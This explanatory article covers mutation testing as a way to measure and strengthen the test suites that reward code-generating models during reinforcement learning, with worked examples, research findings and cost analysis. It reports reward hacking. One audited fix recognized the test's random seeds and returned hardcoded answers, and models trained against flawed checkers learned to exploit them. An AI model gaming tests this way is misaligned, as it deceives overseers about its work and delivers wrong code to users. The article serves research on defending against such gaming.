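# Mutation testing for measuring and strengthening the test suites that reward code-writing models

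## How tests grade generated code, and what a mutant shows about them

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults in a program. A tester takes a working program, makes many copies, each with a small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The more copies fail, the better the tests. The method dates to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), which argued that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. *Mutation 2000* (Offutt and Untch) traces the first idea for it to a class term paper that Lipton wrote in 1971.

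For most of the history of mutation testing, programmers used it to check their own tests. Tests are now also used to train language models to write code. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a program, a computer runs tests on it, and the results set a numerical reward. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs that get a high reward. Benchmarks also run tests to score finished models. If the tests miss a fault, the faulty program gets the same reward or score as a correct one.

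### The reward test suite

A reward test suite is the set of tests whose result decides the reward or score that a generated program gets. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, receives a task statement and returns a program C. In the simplest case each test in the suite T is a pair: an input x and the output y that a correct program should return for it. The standard reward, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, write it, is all or nothing:

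R(C, T) = 1 if C(x) = y for every test (x, y) in T, and 0 otherwise.

A program that fails one test in a hundred therefore gets no reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) instead sets the reward to the fraction of tests that the program passes. The choice matters little here, because a wrong program that passes every test gets the full reward under both rules.

Tasks from real software projects work on the same principle but are more complex. Each task in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from GitHub, combines a snapshot of a code repository, an issue (a bug report or a request for a change), and the tests that came with the developers' fix. The policy sees the repository and the issue but not the tests. It earns a reward of 1 only if its code passes the tests that the fix should turn from failing to passing and still passes the tests that passed before. The developers'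 fix, known as the gold patch, is the reference solution, which the task's builders take as correct. According to *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), such collections admit a task once the gold patch passes the tests and the original code fails them. This check shows that at least one program can earn the reward, but other correct programs may still fail the tests and incorrect ones may pass.

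A task small enough to check by hand shows how the second of these can happen. A parcel weighs w whole kilograms, with w at least 1. The fee is 5 for parcels of up to 10 kilograms, and every kilogram above 10 adds 2. The reference solution is

fee(w) = 5 if w ≤ 10, and 5 + 2(w − 10) otherwise,

and the suite has two tests, fee(3) = 5 and fee(20) = 25. Suppose the policy gets the boundary wrong and writes a program that charges the flat 5 for 11 kilograms as well. The program returns 5 for the light parcel and 25 for the heavy one, and so earns a reward of 1. Anyone who sends an 11-kilogram parcel pays 5 instead of 7.

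### False passes and false rejections

The program with the wrong boundary is a false pass, meaning an incorrect program that passes the suite. A false rejection is a correct program that fails the suite.

False passes in real projects are often just as easy to miss. Django, a Python web framework, has a component that starts the PostgreSQL database's client program and passes it the user's password through an environment variable. One issue was a request to rewrite this component using a function that accepts only text in such variables, so the gold patch converts the password to text. The original test tried only the password "secret", which is already text. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 patches that passed without the conversion.

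One example of a false rejection involves an issue in pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The issue is a request to deprecate one form of input, and it doesn't specify the wording of the warning that users should see. The hidden test requires the exact sentence that the pandas developers chose. Zhang and colleagues looked at one group of eight attempts from a training run, all of which added a warning. The two that reproduced the developers' sentence got the reward, and four others failed only this test.

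Both errors do harm through the way that training turns rewards into updates. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of programs for one task and compares each program's reward r with the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes programs with a positive A more likely and programs with a negative A less likely. If three programs in a group of eight pass, each of the three gets an A of about +1.29 and each of the other five gets about −0.77. If one of the three is a false pass, training reinforces it as strongly as the two correct programs. If all eight get the same reward, every A is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task.

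When tests wrongly reject every reasonable program, all rewards are 0 and the computing time is wasted. When they reject only some, as in pandas, the update favours programs that happen to match a detail the policy could not have known. To estimate the harm, Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym for tests that reject correct fixes, then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 of the original tasks and, separately, on 512 audited tasks of matched difficulty. Over three runs each, the model trained on audited tasks solved 2.4 percentage points more of the held-out tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points more in SWE-bench Pro. However, the two groups of runs overlapped on each benchmark taken alone. Because the audited set was made by removing, repairing and replacing tasks, the experiment also cannot separate the effects of these changes.

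False passes reward wrong behaviour, and they do get into training data. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 solutions from the data behind an open coding model, all of which had passed their tests. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the gold patch on a case described in the issue. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering. A review by a language model put the share of wrong fixes at 6.9%, with no human labels to confirm it. One of the wrong fixes recognized the test's random seeds and returned answers from a hardcoded table.

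How much such rewards damage the policy is less clear. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic problems and planted errors in the checker. Consistent false rejections mostly slowed training, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. Consistent false passes could do lasting harm. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", performance levelled off below the level reached with a correct checker. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the models began writing imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

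Those errors were artificial, and the word was easy to find. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the errors that a real suite already has. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, comes with about three tests per task, and an extended version has about a hundred. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks with either the original or the extended tests. The original tests did reward wrong code. Of 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extended tests, close to half proved to be wrong, and the rest failed because of artifacts of the tests. Yet on held-out tasks, the model trained with the extended tests finished only 0.20 points ahead. The wrong answers also appeared in the model's output before training, which suggests that the reward selected existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones. The runs lasted 400 steps on small models, and Zhang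 limits the claims to that scale.

These errors are worth finding in advance because a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time the policy writes it. Experiments that flip test results at random, such as the controlled ones in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, do not reproduce this, because random errors average out over many attempts.

Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, is not enough to tell whether a suite has such gaps, because a test can execute a line without checking its result. The two parcel tests execute every line of the reference solution, yet the program with the wrong boundary passes both.

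### Mutants, and what it takes to kill one

A mutant is a copy of the reference solution with a deliberate change, usually small. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the reference solution and fails on the mutant. A mutant survives if no test in the suite kills it.

In ordinary software development, programmers mutate the program under test and sometimes discover that it is wrong. A reward test suite has to grade programs that nobody has written yet, so the tester mutates the reference solution instead. Each mutant represents a wrong program that the policy might submit.

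The kill matrix below shows which tests kill each of six mutants of the fee function. Each cell gives the value the program returns. The last column is for a third test, fee(11) = 7, which is not yet in the suite.

| Program | Change | fee(3) = 5 | fee(20) = 25 | fee(11) = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | none | 5 | 25 | 7 |
| m1 | w ≤ 10 becomes w < 10 | 5 | 25 | 7 |
| m2 | w ≤ 10 becomes w > 10 | −9, kill | 5, kill | 5, kill |
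| m3 | 2(w − 10) becomes 2 + (w − 10) | 5 | 17, kill | 8, kill |
| m4 | w ≤ 10 becomes w ≤ 11 | 5 | 25 | 5, kill |
| m5 | w − 10 becomes w + 10 | 5 | 65, kill | 47, kill |
| m6 | w − 10 becomes w − 11 | 5 | 23, kill | 5, kill |

The two original tests kill m2, m3, m5 and m6. Mutants m1 and m4 survive, and m4 is the program with the wrong boundary.

Whether a test kills a mutant depends on three conditions, which Offutt and Untch call reachability, necessity and sufficiency.

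Reachability means that the test must execute the changed code. The test fee(3) = 5 does not execute the formula for heavy parcels, so it cannot detect m3, m5 or m6.

Necessity requires the change to alter the program's state, meaning the values it holds or the path it takes at that moment. A test with a 12-kilogram parcel would run the changed line of m3 but miss the fault, because the excess is 2 kilograms and 2 times 2 equals 2 plus 2.

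Sufficiency means that the altered state must change an output that the test checks. At w = 10, the comparison in m1 is false while the reference solution's is true, so m1 takes the other branch, but that branch computes 5 + 2 · 0, which gives the same result, 5. The check must also be strict enough to detect a changed output. A test that checked only whether fee(20) is greater than zero would accept 17, 65 and 23, so m3, m5 and m6 would pass.

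### The mutation score

The mutation score turns the kill matrix into one number:

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

An equivalent mutant behaves like the reference solution on every input, so no test can kill it and it should be left out of the denominator. Mutant m1 is equivalent because its condition gives a different answer only at 10 kilograms, where both branches charge 5. The two-test suite kills 4 of the 6 mutants, or 67%. Without m1, the score is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Even the lower figure overstates the suite's strength, because the single test fee(20) = 25 kills all four.

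The list of surviving mutants is more useful than the score for repairing the suite. Mutant m4 gives a different result from the reference solution only at 11 kilograms, so the missing test is one at that weight. Adding fee(11) = 7 to the suite kills m4, which returns 5, and raises the score to 5 out of 5. A policy that makes the same boundary mistake now gets a reward of 0.

The score doesn't measure false rejections. The pandas test that requires one particular sentence rejects correct programs, but it would also kill a mutant that changed a single word of that sentence, and the kill would raise the score. A kill matrix built from the reference solution alone can't distinguish overly strict tests from good ones.

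## How mutants are made

A person could choose six changes to the fee function by hand, but measuring hundreds of reward test suites requires a generator, a program that takes a reference solution and returns mutants. The oldest generators apply fixed rules to the code. Newer ones prompt a language model to write mistakes, and a recent variant starts from the task's requirements and breaks them one at a time. Each approach misses certain faults, and the choice of approach can greatly change a suite's mutation score.

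### Rules applied to the syntax tree

A rule-based generator parses the reference solution into a syntax tree, in which every statement and expression is a node. The condition w > 10, for example, is a comparison node with two children, w and 10. The generator visits each node, checks which mutation operators apply to it, and writes a copy of the program with each possible replacement. It needs only the source code, not the task statement or the tests, and it produces the same mutants on every run.

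Written as a short Python program, the fee function looks like this:

```
def fee(w):
    cost = 5
    if w > 10:
        cost = cost + 2 * (w - 10)
    return cost
```

The table gives one example of each common mutation operator. The fee function contains no logical operator, so the example in that row comes from a variant in which members pay no surcharge.

| Mutation operator | Original code | Mutant | Effect |
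|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a relational operator | w > 10 | w < 10 | A 3-kilogram parcel costs −9 |
| Replace an arithmetic operator | 2 * (w - 10) | 2 + (w - 10) | A 20-kilogram parcel costs 17 |
| Replace a logical operator | w > 10 and not member | w > 10 or not member | A non-member pays −9 for 3 kilograms |
| Change a constant | w > 10 | w > 11 | An 11-kilogram parcel costs 5 |
| Delete a statement | cost = cost + 2 * (w - 10) | pass (do nothing) | Every parcel costs 5 |

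Even short programs give a fair number of mutants this way. According to *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), the Python tool mutmut makes about 18 mutants per task on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and about 9 per task on MBPP.

The operators can only make one small change at a time to existing code. A tool limited to those in the table would never produce the missing text conversion in the Django patches, because none of them removes the conversion and keeps the rest of the line. Deleting the whole statement would remove the password altogether, which the original test would catch.

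Tools can add more operators, but most keep the list short. In *LLMorpheus*, Tip, Bell and Schäfer (2024) say that some real faults have no corresponding mutant because the set of operators is limited. *Assessing and Improving the Mutation Testing Practice of PIT* (2016) examined a popular Java tool and found that its set was narrower than the research literature recommends, and that a more comprehensive set gave better results.

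### First-order and higher-order mutants

All the mutants in the table are first-order mutants, which contain one change each. Higher-order mutants contain several, and the combination is sometimes harder to detect than its parts. Suppose a tester replaces the 2 in the surcharge with 1, and the 10 in w - 10 with 0. The first change alone makes fee(20) return 15 instead of 25, and the second alone makes it return 45. Together they turn the surcharge into 1 * (w - 0), which gives the correct surcharge of 20 for a 20-kilogram parcel. The combined mutant therefore passes both original tests, although it charges 16 for an 11-kilogram parcel that should cost 7.

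Cases like this are a reason to use higher-order mutants, but their number grows quickly. The 18 first-order mutants of a typical HumanEval task can form up to 18 · 17 / 2 = 153 pairs, and combining three changes adds more. Most tools therefore make only one change per mutant.

### Mistakes written by a language model

A language model can write faults that no fixed rule describes. In code from a charting library, a model mixed up the variables rightBlock and leftBlock, a fault that depends on what the names mean. In another mutant of the same code, it turned an else branch into an else-if whose condition uses a nearby variable that counts data series.

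When a model writes the mutants, the prompt determines how freely it can change the code. Tip and colleagues replace one piece of code, such as the condition of an if statement, with a placeholder and ask the model to fill the gap with faulty alternatives. BugFarm uses a small model to choose which lines to change, then asks a large one to rewrite the whole method with faults on those lines. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) restricts each mutant to one change on one line, partly because models that edit freely often return code that does not compile. *TestSmith* uses model-written faults alongside syntax-tree mutations and covers logic errors, boundary mistakes, type errors and incomplete handling of cases.

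*A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of language models with rule-based tools. It uses 851 real Java bugs, 605 from open-source projects and 246 from programming-contest entries, each with a corrected version of the program and at least one test that reveals the bug. The researchers mutated the corrected version within three lines of where the bug had been, ran the tests, and compared each mutant's test failures with those of the real bug.

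They counted how many mutants compile, how many are duplicates (identical in text to the original or to another mutant), and how many in a sample are equivalent. For closeness to real bugs they used several measures. A bug counts as matched if the tests that reveal it also kill at least one mutant. A mutant counts as coupled to the bug if the tests that kill it include at least one that reveals the bug. Finally, the Ochiai coefficient measures how far the two sets of failing tests overlap:

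similarity(m, b) = |F(m) ∩ F(b)| / √(|F(m)| · |F(b)|),

where F(m) is the set of tests that fail on the mutant and F(b) the set that fail on the bug. If the bug fails two tests, and the mutant fails those two and six others, the similarity is 2 / √(8 · 2) = 0.5. A mutant that fails exactly the same tests as the bug scores 1.

The table shows the two rule-based tools, PIT and Major, and three ways of prompting DeepSeek-V3. The last row is for the researchers' own prompt, which requests one mutant per line and includes six examples of real bugs.

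| Generator | Compile | Duplicates | Equivalent (sample) | Bugs matched | Mutants coupled | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT (rules) | 100% | 0% | 1.0% | 40.1% | 23.5% | 0.23 |
| Major (rules) | 97.6% | 0% | 2.1% | 66.9% | 38.9% | 0.36 |
| Model rewrites chosen lines (BugFarm) | 77.5% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 58.9% | 48.0% | 0.18 |
| Model fills a gap (Tip and colleagues) | 68.1% | 6.9% | 3.1% | 69.3% | 52.0% | 0.26 |
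| Model writes one mutant per line, with examples | 77.6% | 7.5% | 6.3% | 91.1% | 50.8% | 0.60 |

Rules are clearly better than language models at producing usable mutants. They are also faster, taking less than a tenth of a second per mutant, while a model takes one to nine seconds. About a third of the output from all the models and prompts in the study did not compile. In a sample of 384 of these failures from GPT models, 27% called methods that do not exist and 23% had syntax errors such as unmatched brackets.

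Many reward test suites grade Python, where mutants that call a missing method cause more trouble than they do in Java. Java's compiler rejects the call, so the tester can discard the mutant. Python reports the error only when it executes the call. Any test that reaches the line then kills the mutant, and the mutation score rises even if the test checks nothing about the result.

The figures for equivalent mutants are less certain. Each comes from fewer than a hundred mutants that two researchers examined by hand, and PIT had one equivalent mutant where the last row had six. The gap is clearer among surviving mutants, which are the ones a tester has to read. In samples of about 95 survivors per generator, the rule-based tools had 3 or 4 equivalent mutants, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had between 9 and 13, depending on the prompt.

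The paper's headline result on closeness to real bugs is that model-written mutants match 76% of bugs and rule-based mutants match 44% (42% in the body of the text). The rule-based average is a poor guide to what rules can do because it weights each tool by its number of mutants. PIT made 94% of the rule-based mutants, so the average stays near PIT's own 40%. Major, another rule-based tool, matched 67%, more than BugFarm and nearly as many as the gap-filling prompt.

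Wang and colleagues' own prompt did much better than either, and its lead held up in several checks. When they limited every generator to the same number of mutants, the prompt still matched 89% of bugs, compared with 69% for Major. Including examples of real bugs in the prompt made little difference: on a subset of 306 bugs, GPT-4o matched 85.0% with the examples and 84.7% without them.

The models may also have seen the older bugs in training. The contest bugs avoid this problem for GPT-4o because they date from 2024, after its training data ends. Of these 246 bugs, the researchers' prompt with GPT-4o matched 208 and the rule-based tool Major matched 138. The other two prompts, with the same model, matched 117 and 124, fewer than Major, so using a language model does not guarantee more realistic mutants than a good set of rules.

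All of these rates depend on placing the mutants next to a known bug, but a tester checking a reward test suite does not know where the policy will go wrong. The evidence is also limited to Java and models from 2024 or earlier.

In a preliminary test, asking for several changes per mutant raised the share of coupled mutants from about 38% to 51% with both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It also lowered the share of mutants that compiled, from 82% to 70% with GPT-4o and from 84% to 73% with DeepSeek-V3.

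Model-generated mutants can miss some kinds of faults. Fewer than 6% of the mutants from any model-based generator deleted code, compared with 15% of Major's. A policy can easily leave out a check or a case, so a mutant set that rarely removes code may underrepresent these mistakes. The models often replace an expression with a fixed value, for example a comparison with true. A model also returns only a selection of faults, while a rule-based tool tries every place where its operators apply. If the model doesn't change the boundary in the fee function, the method won't reveal the omission.

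### Mutants that each break one requirement

Mutants made by a rule or an open-ended prompt may leave some of the task's requirements without a mutant. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) instead builds its mutants from the requirements. The benchmark measures how well coding agents write a complete test suite from a specification. It covers 165 open-source command-line applications, including the database SQLite and the search tool ripgrep. Each application has a working implementation, which serves as the reference solution, and a reference test suite. The median suite has 679 tests.

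A coding agent first drafted a specification that describes every behaviour the reference tests check. The agent divided the specification into sections of related requirements, typically about twenty. The researchers then drew a graph that links each section to the tests that check it.

From this graph they chose the target tests, each of which is the one test that should kill a given mutant. Each section gets up to six targets, and no test can be the target of more than one mutant. Where there was a choice, they preferred tests linked to few sections, since these check something specific. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, a standard type in network optimization. Each unit of flow passes through a section and a linked test, and its cost is the number of sections linked to that test. At most six units can pass through a section and one through a test. The solver finds the largest possible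 flow and, among flows of that size, the one with the lowest total cost.

Next, a separate agent took each target test and edited a copy of the implementation. The edited program had to compile, with up to three retries, and had to fail the target test by violating a specific behaviour from the section. For example, ast-grep is a tool that searches code for patterns, and its run command accepts several files according to its specification, but the mutant ignores the second one.

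An agent can easily make a test fail by breaking a large part of the program, but almost any suite would catch such a mutant, so the final stage narrowed the changes. The researchers ran the whole reference suite on the six candidates from each section, ranked them first by whether the target test killed them and then by how few other tests did, and kept the best three. An agent inspected these mutants and the tests that killed them, then edited the code again to reduce unintended failures. Finally, the researchers dropped any mutant that its target test did not kill or that more than 20% of the other tests killed.

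Refinement raised the share of mutants that only the target test kills from 32.4% to 73.0%. The average share of other tests that kill a mutant fell from 1.45% to 0.17%. For an application with 679 tests, that means about one unintended failure per mutant instead of about ten. The finished benchmark averages 74 mutants per application.

This criterion can also favor mutants that fail only on a test's exact inputs. One test for hostctl, a tool that manages a computer's list of host names, adds three domains called site1.test, site2.test and site3.test. When the researchers left out an instruction to change the program's logic, the agent wrote a mutant that fails only for those three names. With the instruction, it wrote one that drops all but the first of any three domains. The target test kills both mutants and no other reference test kills either, so counting kills cannot distinguish them.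 But a new suite that tested the same requirement with different names would kill only the second mutant. The researchers therefore kept the instruction and also searched the finished set for mutants with hard-coded inputs.

The method cannot produce a fault in behaviour that the reference tests ignore, because both the specification and the target tests come from that suite. It also treats any bugs in the reference implementation as correct behaviour. Each mutant breaks one requirement by design, so the set contains few programs based on a misunderstanding of the whole task, though a policy could easily write one. The dependence on existing tests is the most serious limit for checking a reward test suite. The suite would kill every mutant built from its own tests, so the tester would have to draw the requirements from the task statement or another independent source.

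### What the generator does to the score

The original two tests for the fee function score differently depending on the choice of mutation operators. Replacing the sign in w > 10 with each of the other five comparison signs gives one equivalent mutant, w >= 10, and four that the tests kill, for a score of 4 out of 4. Raising and lowering each of the program's four constants by one gives eight mutants, of which w > 9 is equivalent, w > 11 survives and the other six die, for a score of 6 out of 7, or 86%. A tester who used only the first operator would get a perfect score and not discover the gap in the tests at 11 kilograms.

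Wang and colleagues found that the same developer-written tests killed 52% of Major's mutants and 54% of PIT's, but 75% to 79% of those that DeepSeek-V3 wrote. They note that a high score may only mean that the mutants were easy to detect.

Showing the generator the tests can also make its mutants harder to catch. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* had language models write one mutant per task. With one prompt that withheld the tests, the basic test suites caught between 68% and 87% of the HumanEval mutants and between 54% and 78% of the MBPP ones, depending on the model. When the models could see the tests, more of the mutants passed them. But when Wang and colleagues added unit tests to their prompt, the mutation score barely moved, from 0.77 to 0.80 with GPT-4o and from 0.77 to 0.75 with DeepSeek-V3.

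The way mutants are made can determine a test suite's score in advance, and that score then doesn't measure how good the suite is. The reference suites in TestSuiteBench kill every mutant because the researchers removed those that the target tests missed. The best suite-writing agent killed only 55.5% of the same mutants. To find weaknesses in an existing benchmark, Yu and colleagues prompted a model for patches that are wrong but pass the original tests, so the original suite kills none of the mutants that meet the request.

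Mutation scores are comparable only when they come from the same mutants. Anyone reporting a score should name the tool and its operators, or the model and its prompt, and state which mutants they discarded before counting. Two suites can differ greatly in strength even if both score 80%, one on mutmut's mutants and the other on mutants from a model that has read the tests.

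## Running the mutants at an affordable cost

A generator may need only seconds to make a mutant, but the tester may have to run the whole suite to learn whether the mutant survives. Without any savings, the machine time for a collection of tasks is

cost = tasks × mutants per task × time of one suite run.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 tasks have 74 mutants each (the average in TestSuiteBench), and each test suite takes 30 seconds to run. Testing every mutant takes 74,000 runs, or about 617 machine-hours. Spreading the runs across 64 machines cuts the wait to under ten hours but doesn't reduce the total machine time. The tester also has to use more machine time after changing the mutants or the tests.

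Tasks from real repositories take more machine time. A HumanEval program needs little besides a Python interpreter, so one machine can run many mutants quickly. A repository task needs particular versions of a language and its libraries, and sometimes a database. Its builders usually package these in a container, an isolated environment that the tester can start and discard. Each mutant needs a clean container, because tests can leave behind files or records that change the next result. If starting the container, applying the mutant and rebuilding the project add 20 seconds to each run, the total in the example rises from 617 to 1,028 machine-hours. Mutants with endless loops add more time, since they run until they hit a time limit.

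Offutt and Untch group the ways to reduce the computation needed for mutation testing into running fewer mutants, running them smarter and running them faster. For a test suite used to reward a model, whether a method can change the mutation score or hide a surviving mutant matters more than which group it belongs to.

### Savings that leave the score unchanged

The simplest way to reduce test runs is to stop testing a mutant once a test kills it. The full kill matrix for the parcel example, with six mutants and the two original tests, takes 12 test runs. If fee(20) runs first, it kills m2, m3, m5 and m6 in one run each, while m1 and m4 need two, for a total of 8. Running fee(3) first takes 11, because that test kills only m2.

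Stopping at the first failing test saves the least time on weak suites, because a surviving mutant still needs a full run. Suppose a suite kills 80% of its mutants, on average after a quarter of its running time. Machine time falls to 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 of the original, or about 247 machine-hours in the example, and the survivors account for half of that. The score is unaffected, but the tester loses the rest of the kill matrix, which is needed to tell which mutants are redundant.

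The tester can also run each mutant against only the tests that execute its changed line. To find these tests, the tester runs the suite once on the reference solution with a coverage tool that records which lines each test executes. In the parcel example, m3, m5 and m6 need only fee(20).

If no test executes the mutated line, the mutant survives and doesn't need to be run. Aghamohammadi and Mirian-Hosseinabadi (2020), in *The Threat to the Validity of Predictive Mutation Testing*, counted about 3 million mutants in 654 Java projects and found that no test executed 62% of them. However, some lines run only once, when Python loads the file, such as a line that sets a constant. The coverage tool may not link these lines to any particular test, so the tester should run the whole suite on their mutants.

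Mutant schemata reduce the time spent on building. Instead of compiling each mutant separately, the tester puts all of them into one program, with a variable that selects the active one. Here is the fee function with two mutants of its condition:

```
def fee(w):
    cost = 5
    if ACTIVE == 1:
        heavy = w < 10
    elif ACTIVE == 2:
        heavy = w > 11
    else:
        heavy = w > 10
    if heavy:
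        cost = cost + 2 * (w - 10)
    return cost
```

When ACTIVE is 0, the program behaves like the reference solution. The tester builds it once, then runs the tests with the variable set to 1, then 2, and so on. If compiling takes 20 of the 30 seconds in the example, 74 separate mutants need 2,220 seconds per task, while the combined program needs about 20 + 74 × 10 = 760 seconds.

The gain is smaller in Python, which needs no long build, although the tester can prepare one copy of the code instead of 74. In compiled languages, one mutant with a type error stops the whole program from compiling, so the tester must first find and remove the mutants that do not compile. These are common when a language model writes the mutants. Changes to imports or to the structure of a class are also hard to put behind a switch.

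### Weak mutation and operator selection

Weak mutation shortens each run by stopping the mutant just after the changed code and comparing its state with the reference solution's state at the same point. If the states differ, the mutant counts as killed. This covers reachability and necessity but ignores sufficiency, the condition that the difference must reach an output the test checks.

The resulting score is therefore at least as high as the real one and often higher. If a test checks only whether fee(20) is greater than zero, weak mutation still counts m3, m5 and m6 as killed. It would also count m1, an equivalent mutant, as killed by a test at 10 kilograms. This is a serious weakness for a reward test suite, because loose checks on the result are one of the main ways wrong programs pass.

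Weak mutation works as a filter. If the mutant's state just after the fault matches the original program's in every test, its output will match too, so the tester can record the mutant as a survivor and run only the other mutants in full.

Operator selection reduces the number of mutants by using only a few mutation operators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mutant reduction evaluation*, trace the idea to Mathur in 1991 and describe a later set of five operators from Offutt's group. Studies comparing a small set with the full one often found close agreement. In one study reviewed by Gopinath, Alipour and colleagues (2016) in *On The Limits of Mutation Reduction Strategies*, using only statement deletion kept 92% accuracy with 80% fewer mutants.

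Even when scores agree on average, a particular gap can go unnoticed. Deleting any statement of the fee function makes at least one of the two original tests fail, so statement deletion alone gives the suite a perfect score and doesn't reveal the missing test at 11 kilograms. It is also unclear whether choosing operators is better than choosing mutants at random. *Sentinel* (2021), which searches for good combinations of reduction methods, cites an earlier comparison in which operator selection was no better than random sampling.

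### Random sampling

Random sampling needs no knowledge of the program or the operators. *Evaluating Random Mutant Selection at Class-Level in Projects with Non-Adequate Test Suites* (2016) traces it to the doctoral theses of Acree and Budd, who found that 10% of the mutants approximated the full score with 99% accuracy. On average over many samples, the sampled score equals the full score. The standard error measures how far a single sample is likely to be off:

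standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the mutation score and n the number of sampled mutants. With n = 100 and a score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the full score probably lies within 8 points of 80%. Halving the error takes four times as many mutants. The formula fails near the extremes. If the suite kills all 100 sampled mutants, it gives an error of zero, though as many as 3% of all mutants could plausibly survive.

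The error depends mainly on sample size, so sampling works much better for a collection than for one task. In the invented example, running 20 random mutants from each of the 1,000 tasks would take 167 machine-hours instead of 617 and estimate the overall score to within about half a point. For a single task with a score of 80%, the same 20 mutants leave an error of about 15 points, even after correcting for having sampled over a quarter of the task's mutants. If a task has just one survivor, the sample has only a 27% chance of including it, which is a problem for a tester who needs the survivors to repair the suites.

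Sampling can also hide the difference between two suites. Adding fee(11) = 7 to the parcel suite makes it stronger, but only m4 reveals this, so the two suites get the same score on any sample without m4. In *Mutant reduction evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether a reduced set preserves the ranking of test suites as well as their scores. On their measures, two methods that group or rank mutants by the tests that kill them did better than the rest. But both methods need data on which tests kill which mutants, and collecting it means running the mutants, which reduction is meant to avoid.

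Gopinath and colleagues asked how much any method of choosing mutants could improve on random sampling. In their theoretical case, the mutants fall into k groups of equal size, and the same tests kill every mutant in a group. A perfect method picks one mutant from each group. A random sample of k mutants misses any given group with probability (1 − 1/k)^k, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as k grows. The random sample therefore includes mutants from about 63% of the groups, and the perfect method covers 58.2% more groups (1/0.632 = 1.582).

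They then measured the advantage in 39 Java projects. For each project, they used the full kill matrix to construct the perfect selection of mutants after the fact, and drew a random sample of the same size. They found a minimal set of tests that kills the sampled mutants and counted how many of all the mutants those tests kill. In the library commons-lang3, the full suite kills 26,741 mutants. The tests that kill a random sample of about 2,000 mutants kill 22,742 in total, or 85%. The tests that kill the perfect selection kill all 26,741, which is 18% more.

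Across the projects the average advantage was 13.078%, with a range from about 1% to 18%. When the researchers kept only one mutant from each group that the same tests kill, the advantage rose to 17.5%. A real method would do worse, because the kills are not known in advance. The gain from adding new kinds of mutants has no such upper limit, so Gopinath and colleagues recommend more work on mutation operators and less on removing them. All the projects were in Java and had at least 100 tests, so the percentages may not carry over to the short suites of many reward tasks. The recommendation does fit the large differences between generators that Wang and colleagues found.

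### Predicting kills without running the tests

Predictive mutation testing replaces most of the runs with predictions from a model trained on earlier mutation results. The first method predicted whether a whole suite would kill a mutant. According to *Predictive Mutation Analysis via Natural Language Channel in Source Code* (2021), its inputs included the number of tests that cover the changed statement and how often they execute it. The method introduced in that paper predicts the full kill matrix, which records whether each test kills each mutant. The model in *Contextual Predictive Mutation Testing* (2023) takes the code of the mutated method and the test as input.

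The early results looked strong because many predictions were trivial. Researchers scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random killed mutant above a random survivor. Guessing gives 0.5. When Aghamohammadi and Mirian-Hosseinabadi repeated the earlier work on projects the model had not seen, the median AUC was 0.83. They then removed the mutants that no test executes, which anyone with a coverage report can mark as survivors. The AUC fell to 0.51, and the model did worse than guessing on 27% of the test projects. Their improved model reached an average AUC of 0.61.

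Prediction may work better within a single project. Kim, An and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Test-Mutant Relationship for Accurate Fault Localisation*, used kill matrices to find the method that contains a bug. Their tool ranked the right method first for 113 of 224 bugs (50%) with real matrices and for 95 of 194 (49%) with predicted ones, though the two sets of bugs differ. Reward tasks usually come from many unrelated projects, which is closer to the setting where the AUC fell to 0.51.

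Prediction doesn't always save time, either. In *WITNESS*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-ran the method from *Contextual Predictive Mutation Testing* and found that its predictions took longer than real mutation testing in several experiments. Their own method uses simpler models, and its predictions were on average over 1,700 times faster and generally better. A tester can limit the harm from wrong predictions by using predictions only to decide which mutants to run first.

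### A few mutants on each change at Google

Google's codebase has about two billion lines, and its developers run more than 500 million tests a day. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does not calculate an overall mutation score and instead shows developers a few surviving mutants during code review.

The system starts when a developer submits a change for review. It finds which changed lines the tests cover and makes at most one mutant for each covered line. It skips code that developers rarely want to test, such as log messages and time limits. For each mutant, it runs only the tests that cover the mutated line. It then posts a random selection of the surviving mutants as comments on the code, with the total capped at seven times the number of files in the change. The author and reviewers can mark a comment "Please fix"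 or "Not useful", and the engineers use these ratings to write new rules about what to skip.

In a sample of 5,000 changes, generating every possible mutant produced a median of 820 per change. Limiting the system to one mutant per line reduced the median to 77, and also skipping uninteresting code reduced it to 7. The share of reported mutants that developers considered worth acting on rose from 15% to 89%. That figure depends on who responded, since developers rated only about 67,000 of the 2.1 million mutants they saw.

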